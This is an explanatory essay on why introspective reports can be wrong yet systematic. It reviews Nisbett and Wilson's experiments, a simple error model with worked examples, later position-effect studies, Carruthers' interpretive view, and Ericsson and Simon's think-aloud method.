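# Why introspective reports can be unreliable yet systematic enough to study

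## What introspective reports are and how they can be wrong

Introspection is how people learn about their own mental states from the inside, without relying on outside evidence such as a brain scan or a friend's remark. An introspective report is a statement, rating or button press that someone uses to describe what is happening, or has just happened, in their own mind. Doctors collect such reports when they ask patients to rate their pain, pollsters when they ask voters whether they approve of a president, and experimenters when they ask volunteers whether they saw a flash. Reports don't require speech, and Sackur (2026) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Introspection* that researchers can design a task through which macaque monkeys communicate their impression of seeing something.

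Experiments show that many introspective reports are false. But many of the errors are regular. They go in the same direction each time or appear under the same conditions, so researchers can measure them, predict them and sometimes correct for them. How much this helps depends on what causes the regularity, and most of the dispute is about that.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that nearly all of them accept: the process yields judgements about a mind, about one's own mind only, and about its present or very recent state. Some philosophers also require that the process be direct, that it detect a state that already existed, or that it take some effort. An introspective report, by contrast, is defined by its subject matter, however the person arrived at it. This broad definition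 is useful because it leaves open the main question in dispute, which is whether people look inward or make an educated guess.

### Contents, processes and causes

Suppose a woman views two flats and takes the second. On the way home, a friend asks her about the choice. She says she likes the second flat better and keeps picturing her desk under its window. She says she ruled out anything above her budget and then compared the journeys to work. She also says she chose the flat because of the light.

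These remarks have different targets, meaning the things they are about. The liking and the picture of the desk are mental contents. The ruling out and comparing are steps in the process by which she reached her decision. The light is something she thinks caused her to decide as she did.

The friend would need different evidence to check each of her reports. Nobody else can inspect the picture of the desk. Her account of the process is a little easier to check, since a log of which listings she opened, and in what order, might contradict it. Her remark about the light implies that she would have taken the first flat if the second had been gloomy. She never faced that choice, so she could remember every thought she had and still be wrong about what she would have done. To test the claim, someone would have to vary the light over many choices, or show the flat to some people with the blinds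 down and to others with the blinds up.

Edward Titchener, who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell, held that introspection only describes experience. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) wrote that introspective data don't reveal mental causes, which have to be inferred. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt later built a method around much the same restriction. His participants carry a beeper and describe what they were experiencing when it beeped. Hurlburt (1990) explains in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* that he does not ask them why they were having the experience or what brought it on.

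The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reply that mistakes about causes are not failures of introspection, because introspection does not reach causes. This reply is fair, and it preserves a privileged status for reports of experience, but it does not help researchers who use questionnaires to ask people why they did something, such as moving house.

People switch from one target to another without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, mention an acquaintance who tried to say how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he knew exactly how: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That may be a true report of what came into his head, but it doesn't explain how his uncle's name came to mind. Similarly, the woman's picture of her desk may have come before the decision without helping to produce it.

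### Why the method fell into dispute

Doubts about introspection are older than laboratory psychology. In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. William James answered that the thinker could let the thought finish and then immediately look back at it. Wilhelm Wundt, at Leipzig, thought a well-trained observer could watch at least the simpler mental processes without disturbing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual.

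The programme worked rather well for simple sensations. Laboratories came to agree on how far two stimuli must differ before people notice, and that colour experience varies along three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness). An experimenter could control the stimulus in these studies, and another laboratory could reproduce it.

Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg reported thoughts that came with no image, visual, auditory or other. *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* recounts that Wundt and Titchener both rejected the finding, on different grounds. Each side could appeal only to its own observers, and the result was what Sackur calls a "my introspection against yours" standoff. The reports may have been better than their reputation. *Imageless Thought* (2006), a blog post, summarises an argument by Monson and Hurlburt that observers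 in both camps described much the same experiences, and that one camp then redescribed the inconvenient ones, for instance as images too faint to describe. If that is right, the laboratories disagreed about interpretation and hardly at all about data. The blogger found the argument provocative but had not checked it.

John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wanted psychology to study behaviour instead of consciousness. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) complained that when one psychologist failed to reproduce another's finding, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have looked for a fault in the apparatus. Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that introspection was never psychology's dominant method and that psychologists never gave it up, so the usual textbook story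 of its defeat is largely a myth. Philosophers also kept using introspection, as Spener shows for theories of perception in *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*. *Introspection and the Würzburg School* shows that the Würzburg group had a more mundane problem than flawed data, as its leading members died or went their separate ways.

Watson's complaint was a good one all the same. It concerns agreement between observers, however, and observers can agree on something false.

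### Two meanings of "reliable"

The two meanings of "reliable" confuse much of the later argument. When philosophers call introspection reliable, they usually mean that its judgements are mostly true. Eric Schwitzgebel denies that the introspection of current experience is reliable in this sense when he calls it "faulty, untrustworthy, and misleading", a verdict that the philosopher Peels quotes and disputes. When psychologists call a questionnaire reliable, they often mean that the same person will give the same answers again under the same conditions, whether or not the answers are true. It is clearer to use "unreliable" to mean "often false" and to call the psychologists' property repeatability.

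An introspective report can be repeatable but inaccurate. A man who tells a sleep clinic every Monday that he takes an hour to fall asleep, when recordings always show twenty minutes, gives the same false report each time. Accurate reports can also look unrepeatable. Someone who answers truthfully, at random moments, what they are thinking about will say something different nearly every time, but only because their thoughts have changed in between. If the same state came back, an accurate reporter would have to describe it in much the same way. Low repeatability is therefore a bad sign only when there is reason to think that the state stayed the same.

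Accuracy is how closely a report matches its target, so a report can be misjudged if it is compared with the wrong target. At a meeting of experimental psychologists, a critic argued that introspection was worthless because observers who saw letters or figures for an instant reported things that had not been there and missed things that had. Titchener replied that the observers were describing the experience the flash gave them, and that their descriptions could be very wrong about the letters but exactly right about the experience. He was correct, but this makes accuracy harder to check, because anyone could look at the letters on the card but not at the observer's experience.

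### A simple model of error

Where an independent measure of the state does exist, a short equation separates the ways in which a report can go wrong:

report = a + b × state + random error

The term *a* is a constant, positive or negative, that the person adds to every report. Someone who overstates every duration by 100 milliseconds has an *a* of 100. The term *b* is how much the report changes for each unit of change in the state. If *b* is 1, each extra millisecond in the state adds a millisecond to the report. If *b* is 0.5, it adds only half a millisecond. If *b* is 0, the report does not change with the state, and if *b* is negative, the report falls as the state rises. An *a* other than 0 or a *b* other than 1 produces systematic error, which is error that recurs in a predictable way.

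Random error is the scatter that remains, different on every occasion and averaging out to nothing over the long run. Repetition helps with scatter. If single reports of the same state scatter by 100 milliseconds, the average of 25 independent ones scatters by about 20, because the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of reports. Repetition does nothing at all about *a* and *b*. (For yes-or-no reports the comparable quantities are sensitivity, or how well the reports separate a state's presence from its absence, and the response threshold, or how much evidence the person needs before saying yes.)

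An invented example shows why it matters which error a reporter makes. Two people each respond to four displays while a computer times them, and they estimate how long they took after each response. All figures are in milliseconds.

| True duration | A's report | A's error | B's report | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | −150 | 800 | +500 |
| 500 | 250 | −250 | 400 | −100 |
| 700 | 350 | −350 | 400 | −300 |
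| 900 | 450 | −450 | 800 | −100 |
| Average error, ignoring sign | | 300 | | 250 |
| Average error, with sign | | −300 | | 0 |

B does better on both summary rows. Its errors are smaller on average and cancel out, so it has no overall bias, while A is too low every time.

But A is by far the more useful witness, because the true durations of any two trials are enough to find A's rule. Between the shortest trial and the longest, the true duration rises by 600 and A's report by 300, so *b* is 0.5. A reported 150 for the trial that lasted 300, which is half, so *a* is 0. Doubling any of A's later reports gives the exact duration, as long as A keeps halving.

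B's reports have zero correlation with the truth. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.) The best-fitting line is flat at 600, so a researcher who fits the model to B's reports will always guess 600. That guess is off by 200 on average, which is a smaller error than that of either A's or B's raw reports. Average error is therefore a poor way to score reports, because a constant guess can have the lowest error.

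B said 800 for the shortest and longest trials and 400 for the two in between, but four reports are too few to show whether this pattern is chance or a rule. If B gave the same four answers again next week and the week after, the error would be systematic after all, though not in a way a straight line could describe, and a report of 800 would indicate that the trial was either the shortest or the longest. The last term of the equation includes everything the line doesn't capture, and some of that may be systematic.

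### Regular for the wrong reason

A person's reports can be wrong in a regular way even when the person can't sense what they are reporting. A third invented person, C, has no sense of how long a response took but believes that cluttered displays slow people down. C therefore says 400 after a tidy display and 800 after a cluttered one. The two slower trials happened to have cluttered displays, so C reports 400, 400, 800 and 800.

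C is off by exactly 100 each time, with no overall bias and a correlation with the truth of 0.89. C would also give the same reports tomorrow. The fitted line has an *a* of 120 and a *b* of 0.8, and from those figures anyone would take C for a decent observer of their own timing who tends to report a slightly narrower range than the true one.

Suppose the experimenter moves the clutter to the two fast trials and keeps the durations the same. C now reports 800, 800, 400 and 400. The correlation becomes −0.89 and the average error rises to 400. Applying the correction calculated from the first set raises the error further, to 450. A would still report half the true response time. The *b* of 0.8 described a link between clutter and response times in the first set of displays, not a link between C's reports and C's response times. Anyone looking at those displays could have guessed that clutter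 and response times were linked.

People's explanations of their own choices may often be like this. Nisbett and Wilson argued that such explanations rest on implicit causal theories, which are unstated beliefs about what usually causes a kind of response. The woman with the flat says she chose it for the light, and she may be right. But most people believe that good light makes a flat appealing, so she could have given the same answer even if the light had played no part. Finding a hundred tenants who say the same would not help, since they may all be drawing on the same belief. For the same reason, even if observers had agreed with each other, as Watson complained they did not, their agreement would not have been enough to show that their reports were accurate.

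Reports like C's still carry information. Sackur observes that when a person's account of a mental process conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain data, cognitive scientists side with the model, but they can still learn something about introspection from the conflict. Researchers can learn little about C's timing from C's errors, but a good deal about C's theory of clutter. To use the errors this way, they have to know that the errors follow from a theory, and the first four trials gave no sign of this. They therefore need to find out whether a regular report tracks the state, a belief about the state, or something else that happened to vary with it. This is hard because C's reports can be repeatable, nearly right and strongly correlated with the truth even if C has no inside information.

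## The claim that reports rest on theories about causes

In their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour from beliefs about causes, roughly as C estimates response times, and then mistake the explanation for a memory of their thinking. Other psychologists had already doubted that people can observe themselves think. George Miller, for example, wrote in 1962 that only the result of thinking appears in consciousness, not the process. But these sceptics had data only on perception and memory, not on choices or judgements, and they had left two facts unexplained: someone who can't say how they recalled a name can usually say fluently why they took a job, and some of those answers must be right. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where all the answers come from, including the right ones.

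### Causes that people missed

In most of their experiments, the experimenter changes one feature of a situation for only some participants, compares the groups to see whether the feature affected their behavior, and then asks the participants whether it affected them.

In the best-known study, interviewers posing as market researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position had influenced the choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying without success to sway people by changing how the garments smelled.

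In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did what looked like an unrelated word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorising raised the frequency of the target words from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some target words nobody agreed, and for one, 2.44 times as many students agreed as the pairs had probably influenced.

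These figures show that the students were wrong as a group, but they are weaker evidence about any one student. If learning the pairs doubled the frequency of "Tide", about half of the students who said it would have said it anyway. The student who said it was because their mother used Tide may have been right.

An older experiment by Norman Maier bears more directly on individual people's reports. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hard solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and most of them then found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight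 on a cord, before the real one. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not. So even the people who correctly credited the moving cord may only have been naming the hint that seemed most likely to have helped.

People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who acted friendly in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the friendly version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students who watched with the sound off rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both films, so a change in his appearance did not explain the difference. This check could not rule out a change in his accent, which the students also rated. When asked whether liking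 or disliking the man had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent, most students said no. Those who had watched the cold version said instead that these traits had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson caution that if the lecturer's looks and accent were unattractive to begin with, the students who saw the cold film were partly right. In that case, it was the students who saw the friendly film who were mistaken, because they thought his looks and accent had made no difference to them.

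### Causes that people supplied

In other studies, the feature had no effect but people said it did. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, some left out a description of the baby, and some left out both. The cuts changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

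The average is unlikely to have stayed the same because the passage moved some readers more and others less. If the 86% were right that it moved them more, the remaining 14% must have lost, on average, about six times as much feeling as the 86% gained.

Another 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the corridor and some with the picture out of focus. Neither distraction affected their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one rating. Only 27% said so of the poor focus, which Nisbett and Wilson call the one case of reasonably good accuracy in the whole set. In an unpublished study, 60 students estimated how people in general had behaved in three experiments, after hearing how one participant had behaved. They said each time that they had relied moderately on that participant, whether the single case had affected their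 estimates strongly or not at all, so *b* in the error model was about zero.

Nisbett and Wilson call these mistakes "regular and systematic", and their evidence is that outsiders make the same ones. Students whose copies of the Updike scene lacked the two passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students wrongly reported. Outsiders' guesses about which word pairs would influence which answers correlated with the participants' own reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found something similar in their research on emergencies. People are less likely to help a person in distress when more bystanders are present, but the participants denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. Outsiders who heard the experiments described also predicted that the number of bystanders would make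 no difference.

### From the question to the answer

In Nisbett and Wilson's explanation, a shopper who is asked why she picked those stockings thinks of possible causes, mostly ones that she noticed or that the question suggests. She then judges how plausible each would be as a reason for liking a pair of stockings. She names sheerness because it seems plausible, but position doesn't, so she doesn't think of it and rejects it when the interviewer brings it up. She never consults a record of how she decided, although it may feel to her as if she had.

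A person's sense of which causes are plausible can come from several sources. Some causes follow from explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the lights were changing. Others follow from unstated theories that people share, such as the theory that a gift of flowers makes someone happy. People also notice regularities in their own lives, as when a golfer sees that he is always grouchy after a bad round. Nisbett and Wilson trust this source less, because research by Loren and Jean Chapman had shown that people miss strong regularities they don't expect and see expected ones that aren't there. When all of these sources fail, people can pick a cause whose associations match those of the response.

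Private knowledge still plays a small part. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why anyone enjoys parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies were not in the room. An outsider could have supplied the theory that people enjoy parties when they like the other guests, but could not have checked whether this man's enemies were there.

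These theories can be true. People often enjoy parties because of the company, for example. Reports go wrong when a generally sound theory doesn't fit the case, so their accuracy depends on the situation. Nisbett and Wilson predict that reports will be right when the real cause comes readily to mind, is a plausible cause of the response, and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and leaves, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also list conditions under which people should be wrong.

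| What influenced the person | Why the person is likely to overlook it |
|---|---|
| The order or position of the options | It seems an absurd reason for liking something |
| The setting | A question about an object draws attention to the object |
| Something that didn't happen, such as a friendly gesture | People seldom think of absent events as causes |
| Posture, gaze or tone of voice | People have few words for these, so they remember speech better |
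| A small cause with a large effect, such as a hot bedroom behind chronic insomnia | People expect large effects to have large causes |
| Anything that happened long ago | People forget it and fill the gap with a stock explanation |

The 1977 paper did not test most of these predictions. A researcher can still use them to guess, before collecting any answers, where the answers are likely to be wrong and when people will feel sure of them. People should feel sure when the possible causes are few, noticeable and plausible, whether or not any of those causes had an effect.

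The theory is difficult to refute with accurate reports. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say with some accuracy how much weight they give to different pieces of information, but Nisbett and Wilson reply that these people learned explicit rules for weighing the information and may only be reciting them. If a false report is evidence that people lack access to the causes of their judgements, and a true one is evidence only that they have a good theory, then accuracy alone can't settle whether they have access. Nisbett and Wilson accept this, and propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied that test to judgements about a job applicant.

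But they also allow that people will sometimes be more accurate than outsiders about the causes of their own behavior. A man may know that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers, or that he wasn't paying attention to the music. They attribute this accuracy to knowledge of mental contents, not of processes. This is reasonable for each example, but it means that, on their view, being more accurate than outsiders would not be enough to establish access to a process. It is hard to see what would establish it, short of an experiment that held all the private contents constant.

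### How far the experiments reach

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose features they hoped would influence people unnoticed, or that people would wrongly believe had influenced them. But most of the features they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected not to matter did. They offer these wrong predictions as reassurance that they had failed to bias their choice of cases toward inaccurate reports.

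This is only partly reassuring. If two social psychologists could not guess what would influence people, the causes were not obvious, and their own theory predicts that people will be wrong about such causes. The near-total inaccuracy in these studies therefore doesn't show how often people are wrong when they explain an ordinary choice. A large sample of everyday decisions might have included many more cases like the man and the stranger.

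Nisbett and Wilson also concede that a feature may have been necessary for a response without being its most important cause, so participants who named something else could have been right. They add that shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish, and that the students in the film study may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted. The latter seems quite likely, since the experimenter apologised for the viewing conditions just before asking about them. The studies also don't show that people could never report such influences accurately. To show that, they say, researchers would have to interrupt people in the middle of a decision, tell them to attend to their thinking and coach them in doing so. Their results apply to questions asked seconds or minutes afterwards.

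Despite all these qualifications, they sternly warn social scientists that reports about influences on behaviour "may have little value" except for the study of explanations themselves. A researcher will learn little from the answers of Latané and Darley's bystanders about why they held back, but a lot about what people believe about bystanders. Those beliefs matter if they stop people from guarding against the bystander effect.

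### The stockings again

The stocking study is important evidence for this claim, though it tested only 52 people. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full breakdown from a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett. From left to right, the four pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, which works out to 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in seventy tries.

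Later studies have found that position often affects choice, but they disagree about which position people prefer. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found the preference for the right in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and his co-authors also cite an experiment with athletic socks in which passers-by showed this preference only when they were in a hurry, and an American supermarket study in which shoppers made 71% of their choices from the middle two of four rows. In their own counts in Japan, people again favoured the right. Diners took roughly 66, 86 and 129 pairs of chopsticks from the left, middle and right bins, and shoppers who faced four rows of one product took 21% of their items from the left-most row and 29% from the right-most.

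In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, people shown five pairs of identical white socks, arranged one above another, preferred the middle pair. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, call the preference for the middle robust and widespread.

Nisbett and Wilson's argument requires position to have had some effect on those shoppers, though not that people always choose the item on the right. Later work makes such an effect easier to believe. But the studies that only counted which chopsticks or groceries people took, without asking for reasons, don't test the other half of the result, the shoppers' denials that position had influenced them.

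The cause of the position effect is in doubt. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima and colleagues, participants picked goods from shelves with one hand because they wore a blood-pressure cuff on the other arm. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the left-most. Perhaps people tend to choose the goods nearest their free hand. Nisbett and Wilson guessed instead that shoppers look along the row and put off choosing until near the end. They admitted that they didn't know why position affected the shoppers, who hadn't noticed the effect themselves.

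Some of the denials may also have been true. If a quarter of the shoppers would otherwise have chosen each pair, position had to change the choices of only 21 in every hundred to produce the observed split. The other 79 could have said truthfully that position made no difference to them, though any shopper who praised the better knit of one pair was wrong about the stockings, since they were all the same. No one can tell from these data whose choices position changed.

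*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning and remembering. A shopper might feel each pair in turn, find that the last one seemed smoothest, and choose it. She could describe how she decided correctly without knowing why that pair seemed smoothest, which its position might explain. But the interviewers asked shoppers why they had chosen a pair and whether its position had influenced them. Because they asked afterwards, the shoppers had to rely at least partly on memory and reasoning to answer.

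This objection seems right about the stocking study. Nobody asked the shoppers to describe the act of deciding, so the study can't show that such a description would have been false. The objection doesn't affect Nisbett and Wilson's first conclusion, that people often can't report accurately how particular stimuli affected their responses. But their abstract also suggests that people may have little or no direct access to higher mental processes in general. The stocking study doesn't support this broader claim, unless "process" simply means whatever connects a cause to a response.

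Nisbett leaned towards this meaning. In a 1980 textbook, he and Lee Ross wrote that people can't observe how one mental event influences another and can only infer it. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, find this an odd claim to make in a discussion of experimental evidence, because no experiment is needed to show that people can't observe something unobservable.

The shoppers are still partly at fault, because virtually all of them ruled out position as a cause when they could have said that the last pair felt smoother and that they didn't know why.

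The work on position also complicates the comparison with outsiders. Kuehberger and his co-authors found that people can correctly predict the position effect if they have enough detail to imagine the situation. Hardly anyone holds a theory that stockings improve towards the right, so these people must have relied on something besides shared theories. The researchers think they simulated the choice by imagining themselves in the shopper's place and noticing which pair they were inclined to take. Outsiders who read a short summary may fail to predict the effect because they lack detail, and their agreement with the participants is then weaker evidence about how either group arrived at its answers.

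### Interpreting one's own thoughts

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their sensations and what they are attending to, and that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than outsiders do. The philosopher Peter Carruthers disputes much of this. He argues that knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of other people's, because a single mental faculty uses sensory evidence to work out what anyone is thinking, oneself included. In one's own case the evidence includes inner speech and mental pictures, which nobody else can perceive, but a person must still interpret these to identify a belief, a desire or a decision.

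His main example comes from experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, such as one in favour of higher tuition fees. Some believe they had little choice, while others sign a form saying they freely agreed. Afterwards, only the students who think they chose freely report being less opposed to the increase, although the two groups' essays typically don't differ in quality.

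Carruthers thinks these students feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and that they pick whichever answer relieves the feeling. He supports this with studies that gave students several ways to relieve it. When first asked how important the issue is, students say it is unimportant, and then report the same opposition to higher fees as before. He argues that if students had direct access to their real opinion, they would know that reporting weaker opposition was a lie, which ought to make them feel worse.

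Nisbett and Wilson had interpreted such research differently. In a version by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students whose attitudes had shifted after the essay said that they had held the same view a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson thought the students had really changed their attitudes and reported the new ones correctly, but had failed to notice the change. Carruthers thinks the report of the current attitude is itself false, because he sees no plausible way for a questionnaire to create a new belief. But if people do form a new opinion while they consider how to answer, they report it correctly, and the experiment shows that opinions are unstable, not that people misread them.

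Other philosophers have proposed, as a compromise, that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access to their thoughts. Carruthers replies that nobody has given a principled account of when each happens, and that people make up thoughts they never had even in ordinary circumstances, when they should have been paying attention.

A commentator on Carruthers' essay raised a different difficulty. Suppose a woman hears herself say in inner speech that fees should stay as they are. To conclude that she believes it, she needs a reason to think her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. She could hardly have checked this without some other way of knowing what she believed. The commentator allows that Carruthers may not mean this kind of inference by "interpretation". He also points out that examples of error show only that self-knowledge is fallible. Showing that people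 know their own minds no better than other people's would require comparing the two error rates.

### How much access people think they have

Explanations of one's own behaviour may be inferences even though they don't feel like inferences. Carruthers argues that this is because the faculty that interprets minds has a built-in shortcut, the assumption that anyone who thinks they are in a certain mental state is in it. A listener may notice that another person's remark is ambiguous and wonder what was meant, but because of the shortcut, people accept their first interpretation of their own inner speech without noticing that they interpreted it.

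Nisbett and Wilson give more ordinary reasons. People know many private facts about themselves and confuse these with knowledge of how their minds work. They also seldom find out that an explanation was wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well on an especially stressful night, he can say that the stress exhausted him.

All of this assumes that people believe they can see into their own minds. Kozuch and Nichols tested the assumption in five survey experiments and found it only partly true. In the first, 32 students at the University of Arizona read about someone who was paying close attention to his thoughts and still didn't know why he was deciding, thinking or feeling something. They rated how strongly they agreed that this could really happen, from 1 to 7, and averaged 5.34. So they did not think people always know their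 reasons. But another 99 students tended to agree that they could usually see what led them to a decision (5.47), and agreed less that they could see what led to an urge (4.69).

Kozuch and Nichols then asked students about two of the experiments in the 1977 paper, the word-pair study and one in which participants took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. Participants who expected the pill to cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach accepted four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms that the shocks had caused. Only 3 of the 12 the experimenter interviewed said they had made this connection. The Arizona students expected participants to have been aware of it (5.23 out of 7), but did not expect people to be aware that "ocean-moon" had led them to "Tide" (3.19). Half of the 90 students failed a test of whether they understood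 the description, so the comparison is based on about 45 people.

These judgments seem to depend on whether the influence looks like a reason. In another of the surveys, people read that players in a money game gave more when a webcam or a drawing of an eye was on top of the monitor. They were more willing to say that the players knew about the effect of the webcam (3.91 on a six-point scale) than that of the eye (2.71). Being watched is a sensible reason to be generous, unlike seeing a drawing. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account rather well, since people appear to judge what someone was aware of by the same standard of plausibility that they use to judge what influenced them.

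The expectation extends to the timing of decisions. Among students who had not plainly misunderstood the question, 68% thought they would know they were going to flex a wrist by the time the movement area of the brain became active. Only 19% thought this about flinching from a picture of a spider.

Kozuch and Nichols suggest that people overrate their insight into decisions for the same reason that they overrate their understanding of zips and flush toilets. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people thought they knew how such devices worked until they had to explain them in detail. People can see a device's parts, which makes them feel that they understand how it works. They can also notice parts of a decision, such as thoughts and intentions, and they have no way to tell when their explanation of it is complete. None of the five surveys tested this idea.

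Carruthers suspects that the belief in a transparent mind is innate and universal. He reports unpublished pilot work in which the Shuar of Ecuador judged it impossible for a woman to be deciding to fetch water without knowing it. The Arizona students, considering a man who was deciding to go outside without knowing it, gave an average answer of 3.94, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

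## Choosing what to ask and when to ask it

Nisbett and Wilson's participants had to explain their behaviour afterwards, often by answering a question about a cause the researchers had picked. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) reply that people could hardly have answered such questions from memory. They believe people can report accurately on what they are thinking, or have just thought, if asked for the thought itself. They treat a report as an instrument reading, so researchers who collect reports need a theory of how people produce them, just as anyone who uses a pan balance needs at least a rough theory of how it works.

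### What people have available to report

In their model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. The person can put an item into words while it is there, but new items soon push it out. Some items also reach long-term memory, but storing a new one takes eight to ten seconds, and retrieving it later depends on the cue and sometimes brings back the wrong item. No question can recover something the person never attended to.

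For much of their thinking, people are aware only of the result. An adult who adds 3 and 4 just gets 7, and someone who recognises a face isn't aware of comparing features. People notice fewer steps as they practise a skill, so a beginner may be able to describe more of them than an expert can.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work comes between having a thought and saying it.

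- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says them.
- At Level 2, the person has to translate it, for example from a mental picture of a puzzle piece sliding left. This may slow the person down but should not change the course of their thinking.
- At Level 3, the person has to select, interpret or explain. A driver who must call out every hazard has to check each thing she notices against her idea of a hazard, and anyone who must give reasons has to look for them. The model predicts that this work can change the thinking itself.

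Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs, support the last prediction. Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith found that people told to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves than others and did better on a harder version afterwards. Larry Wilder and Donald Harvey then found that people told to state their reasons only in their heads improved just as much as those who spoke aloud. Looking for reasons changed how people solved the puzzle, whether or not they spoke.

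### Thinking aloud, step by step

The think-aloud method aims to keep people at Levels 1 and 2. The researcher first needs a task people can do without an audience. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would help the opponent, so Adriaan de Groot gave expert players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to find the best move while thinking aloud.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, advise researchers to tell participants to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts as they come, without describing or explaining them to anyone. This feels odd because people usually talk to be understood. Participants therefore practise on simple problems such as 24 × 36. If they go quiet, the researcher says something neutral like "please keep talking".

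The resulting transcript is called a protocol. Ericsson and Simon quote these fragments from the multiplication problem, and the arithmetic shows which step each one belongs to.

| Words spoken | Likely step |
|---|---|
| "carry the 2" | 4 × 6 = 24, so keep the 4 and carry the 2 |
| "fourteen" | 4 × 3 = 12, plus the carried 2 |
| "one forty four" | 4 × 36 = 144 |
| "let's see" | Turning to the next part |
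| "seven twenty" | 20 × 36 = 720 |

The last step is to add 144 and 720, which gives 864. The speaker explains nothing, so the researcher has to fill in the right-hand column by working out in advance how a person could solve the problem. Someone who noticed that 24 × 36 equals (30 − 6) × (30 + 6) might say "nine hundred" and "thirty-six" and reach the same answer, so the researcher needs the protocol to tell the two methods apart. Mistakes are even more informative. If a person says "thirteen" instead of "fourteen" and ends up with 854, the slip accounts exactly for the wrong answer. That match would be unlikely if the person were only reciting the textbook method.

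Coding think-aloud protocols by hand is slow. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers each spent about eight hours turning 50 protocols into diagrams of the steps people tried. At that pace, all 4,947 protocols would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded them all in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the two human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

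Protocols also have gaps, because people tend to stop talking when a problem becomes hard. A step missing from a protocol may still have occurred.

What people do say usually matches what they do. The best-known apparent exception is a study by William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp, whose participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48.4% of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell pointed out that someone with no rule at all would still be right half the time. If *k* is the share of trials on which people knew the answer, then

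*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.718

and *k* is 0.436, slightly less than the share on which they stated a correct rule. In their own analysis, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. That is impressive agreement, but these people had just announced a rule and may have felt bound to follow it.

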